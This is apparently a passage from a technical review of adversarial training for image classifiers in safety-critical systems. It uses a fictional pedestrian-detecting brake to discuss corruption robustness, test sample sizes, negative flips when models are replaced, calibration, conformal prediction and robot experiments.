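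Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks and medical images, in work that appeared at a conference in 2025. Like Carmon and colleagues, they use randomised smoothing, whose guarantee depends on the lead of the most frequent label among noisy copies of an image. For a correctly classified image, Xin and colleagues measure this lead only against the dangerous labels:

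$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{top}})-\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{danger}})\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_{\text{top}}$ is the share of copies with the most frequent label, $p_{\text{danger}}$ is the share with the most frequent dangerous label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations.

Suppose a model labels 60% of the noisy copies ($\sigma=0.5$) "pedestrian", 35% "cyclist" and 5% "empty road". The usual guarantee compares "pedestrian" with "cyclist" and covers changes of length up to 0.16. If the brake responds to cyclists in the same way, only "empty road" is dangerous, and the guarantee extends to 0.47. Clean accuracy stays the same because the model is unchanged. Xin and colleagues also train models to enlarge these guarantees, and report that overall accuracy stays largely the same.

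### From class errors to safety claims

An engineer should therefore begin with the hazards and work out which errors lead to them. For the fictional brake, the result might be:

| What is there | What the detector reports | Effect | What the claim must limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | nothing | the car does not brake | miss rate for pedestrians |
| Nothing | pedestrian | ghost braking | false alarms |
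| Pedestrian | cyclist | the car brakes anyway | nothing, if the brake treats both alike |
| Parked car | parked truck | the car brakes anyway | nothing |

The last two rows need evidence from the rest of the system. If the car predicts that cyclists move faster than pedestrians, mistaking one for the other could make it brake too late, so the claim must also limit that error. A class's clean error counts harmless and dangerous confusions together, which makes it too coarse for this purpose. The test report should state how often the detector mistakes each class for every other class, with and without an attack.

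Even the miss rate for pedestrians is an average. Model A misses 1% of them in ordinary use, which meets the 2% limit. But if one pedestrian in ten appears at night, it could be missing 0.5% by day and 5.5% at night. If the brake also has to work at night, the case needs a separate claim for night-time performance. The same applies to children, wheelchair users or half-hidden people if the hazard analysis gives reason to expect more misses or worse harm. Model B needs the same breakdown, since adversarial training may have added most of its errors in the groups where Model A was already weak.

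### How many test cases a claim needs

Each separate claim needs its own test cases. If a detector's true miss rate is $p$, the chance that it finds all of $n$ independently chosen pedestrians is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 2%, a perfect test result must have a chance of no more than 5% when $p$ is 2%:

$$0.98^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}\approx 148.3.$$

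The test therefore takes 149 cases if the maker allows no misses, 236 if it allows one, and 313 if it allows two. The maker has to fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

A test with 149 cases is also hard to pass. Model A, with a true miss rate of 1%, would complete it without a miss only 22% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the maker can accept up to 12 misses, and Model A would pass about 79% of the time.

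Splitting the claim by group requires more test cases. Ten groups need at least 149 cases each, or 1,490 in total, and if the maker wants 95% confidence that all ten claims are true together, each group needs 263. Rare groups are the hardest to sample. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a random sample would need about 30,000 pedestrians to include 149 wheelchair users, so the maker would have to seek them out or stage the scenes.

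The cases must also be independent and representative of the conditions in the claim. A hundred and forty-nine frames of the same person crossing the road are closer to one case than to 149. For the security claim, the same calculation covers only the attacks the testers ran.

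## Does adversarial training help in fog, noise and new places?

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier more accurate on noisy images and less accurate in fog or low contrast. It seldom helps on photographs from new places, and it can make a model rely more on the background. A car's camera is exposed to all these conditions without any attacker, so they fall under the safety claim.

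### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard test sets for corruptions, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of damage to ordinary test images at five levels of severity. The four groups of corruptions are noise, blur, simulated weather such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. A model's corruption accuracy is its average accuracy over all the corruptions.

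Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C. These are some of their results:

| Test images | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in low light) | 67.7% | 82.8% |
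| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

The adversarially trained model's average accuracy is almost 4 points higher than the ordinary model's. But researchers often use the mean corruption error instead, which divides a model's error on each corruption by the ordinary model's error and then averages the ratios. The adversarially trained model is 8% worse by that measure, because its error in fog is 2.7 times the ordinary model's, which raises the average more than the halved error under glass blur lowers it. A maker could therefore use the same measurements to report that adversarial training made the model better or worse.

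Neither summary accounts for how often each condition occurs or includes clean images. Suppose every image is either clean or as grainy as the shot-noise images. By the figures above, the adversarially trained model would make fewer errors overall only if more than about 37% of the images were grainy.

### Coarse and fine structure

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting images into striped wave patterns of different frequencies. Broad waves (low frequencies) carry coarse structure, such as large areas of light and dark, and narrow waves (high frequencies) carry fine detail, such as texture. Natural images consist mostly of broad waves, but random noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it disturbs fine detail relatively more. Blur removes fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly alter the coarse structure.

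According to Yin and colleagues, adversarial training makes a model ignore fine detail and rely on coarse structure. Attacks on an ordinary network contain more fine detail than natural images do, so ignoring it makes many of these attacks less effective. To test the idea, they added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 test images, each at the same strength. The ordinary network made many errors with all but the broadest waves. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors with narrow waves but somewhat more with the broadest ones. When they added noise made up only of very broad waves, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one.

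In a second experiment, a network was trained without attacks, behind a filter that removed fine detail from every image. It was more accurate than the ordinary network under shot noise (74.5% against 67.7%) and Gaussian blur (89.3% against 72.7%), but less accurate in fog (81.9% against 90.0%) and at low contrast (69.2% against 82.3%). This is good evidence for the explanation, because reliance on coarse structure was enough to produce the same pattern.

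The explanation works less well for fog. If fog does harm by disturbing broad waves, training on similar disturbances should help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency. The network became more resistant to broad waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a model can fairly easily learn to ignore fine detail, but not the coarse structure that makes up most of an image. An engineer therefore cannot predict a detector's performance in fog from frequencies alone. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) accepts the general pattern but proposes a more rigorous way to measure a model's sensitivity to each frequency.

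### Training with a small budget

Much of the earlier research tested published robust models, whose developers had chosen the perturbation budget to resist attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) instead chose the budget to resist corruptions. An ordinary network had 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, while the usual budget of 8/255 lowered it to 73.8%. Ford and colleagues had earlier reported that even the usual budget improved accuracy, and Kireev and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the network and training settings.

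Adversarial training with the small perturbation budget lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 95.1% to 93.3%. If the corrupted images in deployment resembled the benchmark's mix and made up more than about 18% of all images, this model would make fewer errors overall than the standard one. The benefit was much smaller on larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, where the same method raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7%.

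Results for individual corruptions also show what a better budget cannot repair. In this experiment the budget limits the total length of the change, and researchers usually set it to 0.5:

| CIFAR-10-C images | No attack in training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
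| Low contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Accuracy in fog and at low contrast fell with every increase in the budget, starting with the smallest one tested, 0.01. Average accuracy was highest at 0.1, a fifth of the usual budget. A manufacturer who chooses the budget to suit the weather will therefore train against much weaker attacks than the threat model allows. Kireev and colleagues chose their budgets using the same corruptions on which they reported results, which could have made the method look better than it is, but they arrived at the same choice on CIFAR-10 when they used four other corruptions.

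The small changes used in adversarial training surprisingly help against corruptions, even though most corruptions alter an image by at least ten times as much. Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on random noise of one fixed strength. The noise-trained network specialised in that strength, and its loss was higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Adversarial training avoids this because it covers every change up to the budget. Leaving half the training images clean largely removed the specialisation and raised the noise-trained network's accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%, although the test corruptions included the same type of noise.

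For bad weather alone, other methods work better than adversarial training. AugMix blends several random transformations of each training image. With an added term that rewards consistent predictions, it reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 95.0% on clean images. Adding a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's inner layers raised that CIFAR-10-C accuracy to 89.6%. In Yin and colleagues' study, AutoAugment, another set of random transformations, improved accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 94.6%.

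Methods designed for corruptions don't necessarily protect against attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested CARD-Deck, then the leading method on RobustBench's separate ranking for corruptions. CARD-Deck had 96.5% clean accuracy and 83.5% accuracy under a mix of corruptions and new photographs, but only 1.0% robust accuracy.

Even for a single corruption, which model performs better can depend on severity. On the 100-class ImageNet task, Kireev and colleagues tested a network trained against attacks that leave an image looking similar to the original to a human viewer. It was less accurate than an ordinary model at the lowest severity (61.7% vs. 70.9%) but more accurate at the highest (29.1% vs. 25.4%). The network was also larger, so its training may not explain the difference. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a model's advantage can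 disappear when a shift becomes only slightly stronger. A test in light fog is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in dense fog.

### New photographs and effective robustness

Simulated fog is a computer effect added to an existing photograph. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues instead tested 204 ImageNet models, including adversarially trained ones, on unmodified images from new sources. One test set, ImageNetV2, contains new images collected by repeating the process used for the original ImageNet test set. Another, ObjectNet, shows household objects in varied scenes, and two more consist of video frames.

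Models with higher clean accuracy usually do better on new images too, so a simple comparison can mistake a generally better model for a more robust one. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues used 78 ordinary models to estimate $\beta(x)$, the accuracy on new images that one would expect from a model with clean accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual and expected accuracy:

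$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

They also defined relative robustness, which compares a modified model $f'$ directly with the model $f$ from which it was derived:

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f')-\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f).$$

Suppose an ordinary model has 80% clean accuracy and 68% accuracy on new images. Adversarial training lowers these figures to 70% and 60%. If ordinary models with 70% clean accuracy typically reach 56% on new images, the trained model's effective robustness is +4 points. But its relative robustness is −8 points, so the maker would have done better to keep the ordinary model.

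The video test sets score each model on its worst frame among several that look nearly identical to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set and +4.9 on the other, so they were steadier from frame to frame than their clean accuracy would suggest. But their average relative robustness was −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second. Relative robustness matters more when a maker chooses between two detectors, because a safety claim sets a limit on errors.

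On ImageNetV2, resistance to attack had almost no correlation with effective robustness (−0.05), and average accuracy on corruptions correlated only weakly with it (0.24). Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural test sets, but the gains were small. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and also found that pre-training on more data helped with natural shifts. Among models with the same architecture, it found a trade-off between natural robustness and resistance to attack.

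ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, is an exception. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of +22.7 points there and a relative robustness of +5.7, so it was better in absolute terms too. Kireev and colleagues found no such gain on a 100-class version of ImageNet-R when they trained with small budgets. Their ordinary model and both adversarially trained ones scored 33.2%.

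### Reliance on backgrounds

A detector that has learned to associate pedestrians with pavements may fail at a harbour or on a farm. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can strengthen such associations. They analysed a model that predicts a number $Y$ by multiplying each feature in $X$ by a weight in $\theta$ and adding up the results. If an attacker may change the features by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst squared error on an input is

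$$\big(\,|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_*\big)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary error and the second is the most an attacker can add to it. If the threat model limits the total length of the change, $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If it limits the change to each feature, $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

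For example, suppose a model has one feature for a person's shape and one for the background, and both equal $Y$ in all the training data. A model that uses only the shape has weights 1 and 0, and an attack of length $\varepsilon$ can shift its prediction by $\varepsilon$. With weights of 1/2 and 1/2, predictions on ordinary inputs stay the same, but the attack can shift them by only about $0.71\,\varepsilon$. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that also uses the background. In a new place where the background feature no longer matches $Y$, that model's prediction is wrong by half the difference between the background feature and $Y$.

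If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, spreading the weights has no advantage, because their absolute values add up to 1 in both models. But if the background feature is three times as large as the shape feature, a weight of 1/3 on the background alone fits the training data equally well and cuts the attacker's effect to $\varepsilon/3$. The most robust model then gives no weight to the person's shape. Moayeri and colleagues found the same dependence on scale when background and shape were only partly correlated.

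They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on five datasets and found that the networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, especially when training limited the total length of the perturbation. They also compared the models by dividing accuracy under a shift by clean accuracy. This ratio was about the same for all models on ImageNet-C, but it was lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet, which has unfamiliar backgrounds and viewpoints.

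The ObjectNet ratio alone is weak evidence of background reliance, because it can fall when clean accuracy falls. Taori and colleagues fitted their trend for ordinary models to the log-odds of accuracy, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. If a shift lowered every model's log-odds by 1.5, a model with 76% clean accuracy would drop to 41% and one with 60% would drop to 25%. The ratio would fall from 0.54 to 0.42 even if both models used backgrounds in the same way. The direct measurements of background reliance from the other datasets are more convincing.

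### Attacks in fog

Weather also affects the security claim, because an attacker can act in bad weather too. Li and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of 706 robust models on corrupted images and new photographs, with the same attack budget as on the original images. On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fog lowered it by 30 points and low contrast by 32.

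Under these shifts, the robust accuracy of the largest 2023 network from Wang, Pang and colleagues fell from about 71% on the original CIFAR-10 images to 44.4%, and its clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 76.0%. Li and colleagues observe that more robust models lose more percentage points, but this is partly because they start with higher robust accuracy. A less robust model in the same comparison fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, which is fewer points but a larger share of its robust accuracy.

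For most shifts, robust accuracy on the original images predicted robust accuracy on the shifted images well, and the relationship was close to a straight line. The prediction was much less reliable for fog, contrast changes and noise. Under Gaussian noise, for example, robust accuracy fell by 9 points on average but by 46 for one published training method. In fog on ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by only about 1 point for every 10 points gained on the original images. If the fitted lines held up to perfect robust accuracy on the original images, robust accuracy under shift would reach 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. These estimates are rough, because the best CIFAR-10 models in the study had a robust accuracy of only about 70%, but they suggest that improving robust accuracy on the original images won't be enough to protect models under shift.

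### A test for each condition

The maker of the fictional brake therefore cannot use Model B's 40% miss rate under attack as evidence of how the model will perform in fog, with a new camera or in a new city. The maker also cannot reuse Model A's weather tests for Model B, because adversarial training may have improved some results and worsened others. The model that will be in the car needs a separate test for each condition the brake can foreseeably meet.

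An advantage in light fog may vanish in dense fog, so the tests should cover several severities. Testing night-time grain, fog, glare and rain at three severities each gives the maker twelve separate claims, and supporting each 2% limit takes at least 149 pedestrians. The security claim needs attacks on images from the same conditions, unless the threat model excludes them for a stated reason.

Simulated corruptions are useful for screening because they are easy to produce and repeat. If Model B misses far more pedestrians than Model A in simulated fog, the maker knows what to investigate first. But the final evidence should come from the brake's own camera in real fog, because results on simulated corruptions poorly predicted results on new photographs. Testing for a new site also requires images from that site, including pedestrians against backgrounds that were rare in training.

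A fitted line like those of Li and colleagues could reduce the number of tests, but only after someone has tested many detectors in the relevant condition. Even then, it would predict a typical detector's result, and the brake's detector could be an exception.

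## Does earlier test evidence still hold for the robust model?

Model B can miss pedestrians that Model A found, even if its overall miss rate is no higher. Most of Model A's test results therefore stop supporting the assurance case once Model B replaces it in the car. The replacement can also introduce a type of error that the old tests did not cover, and it changes the confidence scores that other parts of the brake may rely on.

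### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define a negative flip as an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose two detectors each miss 30 of the same 1,000 pedestrians:

| | New detector finds | New detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds | 950 | 20 |
| Old detector misses | 20 | 10 |

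Both detectors miss 3% of people, so a report that gives only miss rates would show no change. But the new detector misses 20 people whom the old one found, a negative flip rate of 2%.

The change in error equals negative flips (inputs only the new model gets wrong) minus positive flips (inputs only the old model gets wrong), so the negative flip rate is at least the increase in error. Model A misses 10 pedestrians in 1,000 and Model B misses 30, so B misses between 20 and 30 people whom A found. In the 2017 comparison by Mądry and colleagues, clean accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points, so at least 7.9% of the test images were negative flips.

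The actual rate can be well above this minimum. Yan and colleagues compared two ordinary ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies about 5.2% negative flips. When they retrained a smaller network, its error rate barely changed, from 30.24% to 30.29%, but 6.44% of the images were negative flips. Independent mistakes would have produced a rate of about 21%, so the two versions failed on many of the same images, but not all.

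Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. In a robustness negative flip, the attack search finds no successful change to an image against the old model but finds one against the new model. The search has to start afresh for each model, because an attack built against one may not work on the other. They took seven published robust CIFAR-10 models, numbered from least to most robust, and replaced one with another. These are four of the replacements, with a budget of 8/255:

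| Replacement | Clean error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 by model 5 | 14.7% → 12.9% | 3.3% | 41.6% → 40.7% | 6.3% |
| Model 1 by model 5 | 13.0% → 12.9% | 4.1% | 44.2% → 40.7% | 5.4% |
| Model 6 by model 7 | 14.7% → 10.3% | 1.4% | 39.5% → 36.7% | 4.0% |
| Model 1 by model 7 | 13.0% → 10.3% | 2.1% | 44.2% → 36.7% | 3.3% |

In the first row, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points, but 126 of the 2,000 attacked test images became vulnerable. Across ten such replacements, negative flips ranged from 1.35% to 4.09% and robustness negative flips from 3.25% to 6.30%. The new model was better on both measures in 14 replacements, and Angioni and colleagues selected the ten with the most robustness negative flips, so typical rates are somewhat lower.

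These measurements cover switches from one ordinary model to another and from one robust model to another, but not from an ordinary model to a robust one. That switch changes the training objective as well as the parameters, so there is little reason to expect fewer flips. In the brake example, flips matter mainly to the safety claim, because Model A finds only 100 of 1,000 pedestrians under attack. Model B finds 600 under attack and can miss at most the 100 that Model A found.

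A claim about the average miss rate needs only a new measurement on Model B. Negative flips, where Model B fails on inputs that Model A handled correctly, weaken evidence about particular scenes more. For example, the maker may have excluded tunnels from the operating domain because Model A failed there, or added a radar that works well where Model A is weak. If Model B fails under bridges instead, neither measure addresses the new problem.

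### Training for fewer flips

Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising a new model for departing from the old one's outputs on images that the old one got right. With this penalty, Yan and colleagues cut their retrained network's negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, with almost no change in error. But the method doesn't account for attacks, and when Angioni and colleagues used it to fine-tune robust models, robust error rose by 15 points on average.

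Their own method starts from the new robust model, $f_{\text{new}}$, and trains a copy $f$ to keep the following loss small even under the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\gamma L\big(y,f(x')\big)+\alpha D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{new}}(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{old}}\text{ is right on }x'\}\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big).$$

The first term rewards the correct label. The second keeps the copy close to the new model everywhere, and the third keeps it close to the old model wherever that model was right. $D$ measures the difference between two models' outputs, and the three weights add up to 1. Over the ten replacements, this training lowered negative flips from an average of 2.9% to 1.9%, but it lowered robustness negative flips only from 4.9% to 4.7%, so a maker would still have to look for flips afterward.

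### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same classification after any small change to an image. But some small changes alter what the image shows, and a model that keeps the same classification after those is excessively invariant. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with handwritten digits from MNIST. In one example, editing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but robust models still classified it as a 3.

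In the main experiment, a program looked for the training digit of another class most similar to each of 100 test digits, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to resemble that one, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

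Tramèr and colleagues gave the altered digits to a model with 87% certified accuracy on the MNIST test images for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

| Digits altered | Alterations that changed the label for people | Model agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 by hand | 88% | 12% |

The proof was correct, but the answer it guaranteed was wrong on many of these digits. The model kept the original label for 96% of the digits the program altered, and an ordinary robustness test would have counted all of those answers as correct. An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the program's successful alterations, while the five robust models in the same comparison agreed on only 8% to 27%. Agreement fell further as the training budget increased.

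A change of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so these percentages do not transfer to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image set on which models could resist such large changes. They expect the same problem in other tasks as models become more robust, and cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

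At night, a much smaller budget could be enough, because a barely visible pedestrian may differ from the dark road by at most 8/255 in every pixel. Adversarial training on an image of the empty road then teaches the detector to report nothing even when the pedestrian is there. Model B could then miss a pedestrian whom Model A would have found, even without an attacker. A tester could check for this by inserting pedestrians into pictures of empty roads, raising their contrast step by step, and recording the contrast at which each detector first reports them.

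### Confidence scores and fallback rules

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Safety designs often act when confidence falls below a threshold, for example by discarding the detection or handing control to the driver. If Model A's correct pedestrian detections typically score 0.95 and Model B's 0.75, discarding detections below 0.8 would keep most of A's and lose most of B's.

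*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models with ordinary models of the same architectures. The robust models were generally less confident, both when they were right and when they were wrong. A fallback rule has to separate right answers from wrong ones, so lower confidence in both does not necessarily help. On clean CIFAR images, confidence separated the two about equally well in both kinds of model, and in a small ImageNet comparison the ordinary model did best.

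Under gradient attacks, the ordinary models tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while the robust models' confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that this advantage did not extend to an attack based on random search, probably because the robust models had adapted to the attacks used in training. They also report that the robust models were better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched the share of answers that were correct. That result is less convincing because the average calibration error they report for ordinary CIFAR-10 models, 0.67, seems far too high for models that are confident and usually right.

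Developers often correct a model's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a constant, called the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence but doesn't change the order of the classes, so clean accuracy stays the same. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that this correction significantly lowered the measured robustness of over-confident models. Since the model's answer to any input had not changed, the correction must have helped the attacks find errors that already existed. The security tests should therefore include a search for adversarial inputs on the recalibrated model.

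### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the version that Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied, each label $y$ receives the score

$$S(x,y)=1-f_y(x),$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to it. The developer computes the scores of the correct labels on a separate calibration set and finds the threshold $Q$ that about 90% of them do not exceed. For a new image, the set contains every label with a score of at most $Q$.

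The coverage, or share of sets that contain the correct label, is then about 90% for any model if the new images come from the same source as the calibration images. But $Q$ depends on the model's probabilities, so a threshold calculated for Model A doesn't guarantee this coverage for Model B. An attack also breaks the guarantee, because attacked images differ from the calibration images.

Qian and Xing therefore attacked the calibration images too. The table shows their results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10's ten classes, with a calibration budget of 8/255 and a target of 90%:

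| Training budget | Coverage, test attack of 8/255 | Labels per set | Coverage, test attack of 2/255 | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89.3% | 8.0 | 93.0% | 8.0 |
| 4/255 | 90.7% | 4.4 | 93.6% | 4.3 |
| 8/255 | 91.4% | 2.7 | 91.3% | 3.0 |
| 12/255 | 90.0% | 1.1 | 70.7% | 1.2 |
| 16/255 | 90.3% | 1.5 | 67.1% | 1.8 |

When the test attack matched the calibration attack, coverage stayed close to the target, and adversarial training made the prediction sets much more useful by making them smaller, since a set with eight of ten possible labels barely narrows down the answer. But the two models trained with the largest budgets fell to about 70% coverage under the weaker attack, even though a weaker attack should be easier to withstand. These models had probably learned to recognise the single-step attack used for training, calibration and testing, and did worse when its traces were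 faint.

Suppose a fallback rule brakes the car whenever the prediction set includes "pedestrian". Lower coverage would then lead to more missed pedestrians, and larger sets would lead to more braking when no pedestrian is there. The maker would need to recalibrate with Model B, then measure coverage separately on ordinary images and at several attack strengths, including weak ones.

### What to repeat and what to keep

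How much of the old evidence survives depends on whether it describes the brake's task or Model A's behaviour:

| Evidence from Model A's case | What to do for Model B |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | keep after review |
| Operating domain and error limits | keep after checking for assumptions about Model A |
| Test images and their labels | reuse, and add cases for new weaknesses |
| Miss rates and false alarms, including those by group and weather | measure again |
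| Attack tests | repeat with attacks built against Model B |
| Confidence thresholds and prediction sets | recalibrate, then test again |
| Tests of the complete brake | repeat wherever the detector's output affects the result |
| Tests of the brake hardware alone | keep if the hardware and its commands are unchanged |

The hazards remain the same whichever detector causes them. The review should add new causes, such as missing a faint pedestrian, and check whether the existing safeguards still cover them. It should also check the new detector's speed, because a larger network that processes fewer frames per second has fewer chances to detect a pedestrian in time to brake.

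Recordings from cars that used Model A can save some of the work. Running Model B on them shows which pedestrians it would have missed, but not how the car and driver would have behaved afterwards. The recordings have to include plenty of scenes that Model A handled correctly, because if the maker saved only Model A's failures, they contain no negative flips.

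## What happened in robots, vehicles and clinics?

In seven test scenarios, a mobile robot misread 2 gestures after ordinary training and 18 after adversarial training with a budget of 2/255. Ordinary networks also drove better than adversarially trained ones in a driving simulator. Models that classify cancer lost much less accuracy, though they faced much weaker attacks. The safety case for the SMIRK emergency brake doesn't cover attacks, while tests of commercial traffic-sign recognition mostly measured the effects of attacks.

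### A robot that follows people

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network classifies camera images into three gestures, which turn following on, turn it off or leave it unchanged. A second network turns 541 distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR) into one of seven movement commands.

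They trained the gesture network with three budgets and ran each version through the same seven scenarios, such as facing direct sunlight or an operator in a surgical mask. Only misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot's mode counted as errors:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy on held-out images | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1/255 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2/255 | 71.9% | 18 |

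The smaller budget more than quadrupled the clean error without adding any wrong switches, but there were so few wrong switches that the true rate could easily have doubled without detection. The larger budget did not provide much security. After training, the network classified only 32.5% of attacked training images correctly, about the same as guessing among three gestures. Lechner and colleagues had retrained only the last few layers of an existing network, which may have kept it from learning features that resist attack.

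For the LiDAR network, they replaced the usual small neighbourhoods with sets of inputs that describe a hazard. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_i}L\big(z_i,f_\theta(x)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, each set $D_i$ contains scans with an obstacle close in front, and $z_i$ stands for the commands that do not drive the robot forward. The constant $\lambda$ weights this requirement. The program calculates an upper bound on the loss in each set instead of searching for the worst scan, so a low enough bound proves that the network meets the requirement.

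| The robot must not drive forward if | Accuracy on held-out scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| no requirement | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| three neighbouring readings are at most 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| any reading is at most 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| the same, with other readings up to 4 m instead of 3 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Only the ordinary network completed all seven scenarios, but an altered scan could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other networks were immune to such attacks, but two of them could not get through a narrow hallway and the strictest failed every scenario. Even completing all seven is weak evidence of safety, because if they were a random sample, a robot that fails 35% of the time would still have a 5% chance of doing so.

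Lechner and colleagues distinguish three types of error. A transient error affects one input but none of its close neighbours, a conditional error affects one region of inputs, and a systematic error affects all inputs. They classed the misread gestures as transient because they occurred in every scenario. The LiDAR errors were conditional, since the networks with the first two requirements failed only while driving forward, close to the situations the requirement covered. A brake that waits until several frames agree can filter out some transient errors, but a conditional error lasts as long as the situation that causes it.

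The paper also proves that the average loss is no higher inside the hazard sets than outside them. The proof assumes that training pushes the worst loss inside the sets below a threshold while the loss on ordinary training data stays above it, so the result follows almost directly from these assumptions. The proof compares two regions of one network and does not show that the requirement added errors. The robot tests are better evidence that it did.

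### Newer training methods

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 models to see whether newer techniques had fixed the loss of clean accuracy. They tried larger networks, smoother activation functions, different training settings and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's parameters as well as its inputs during training.

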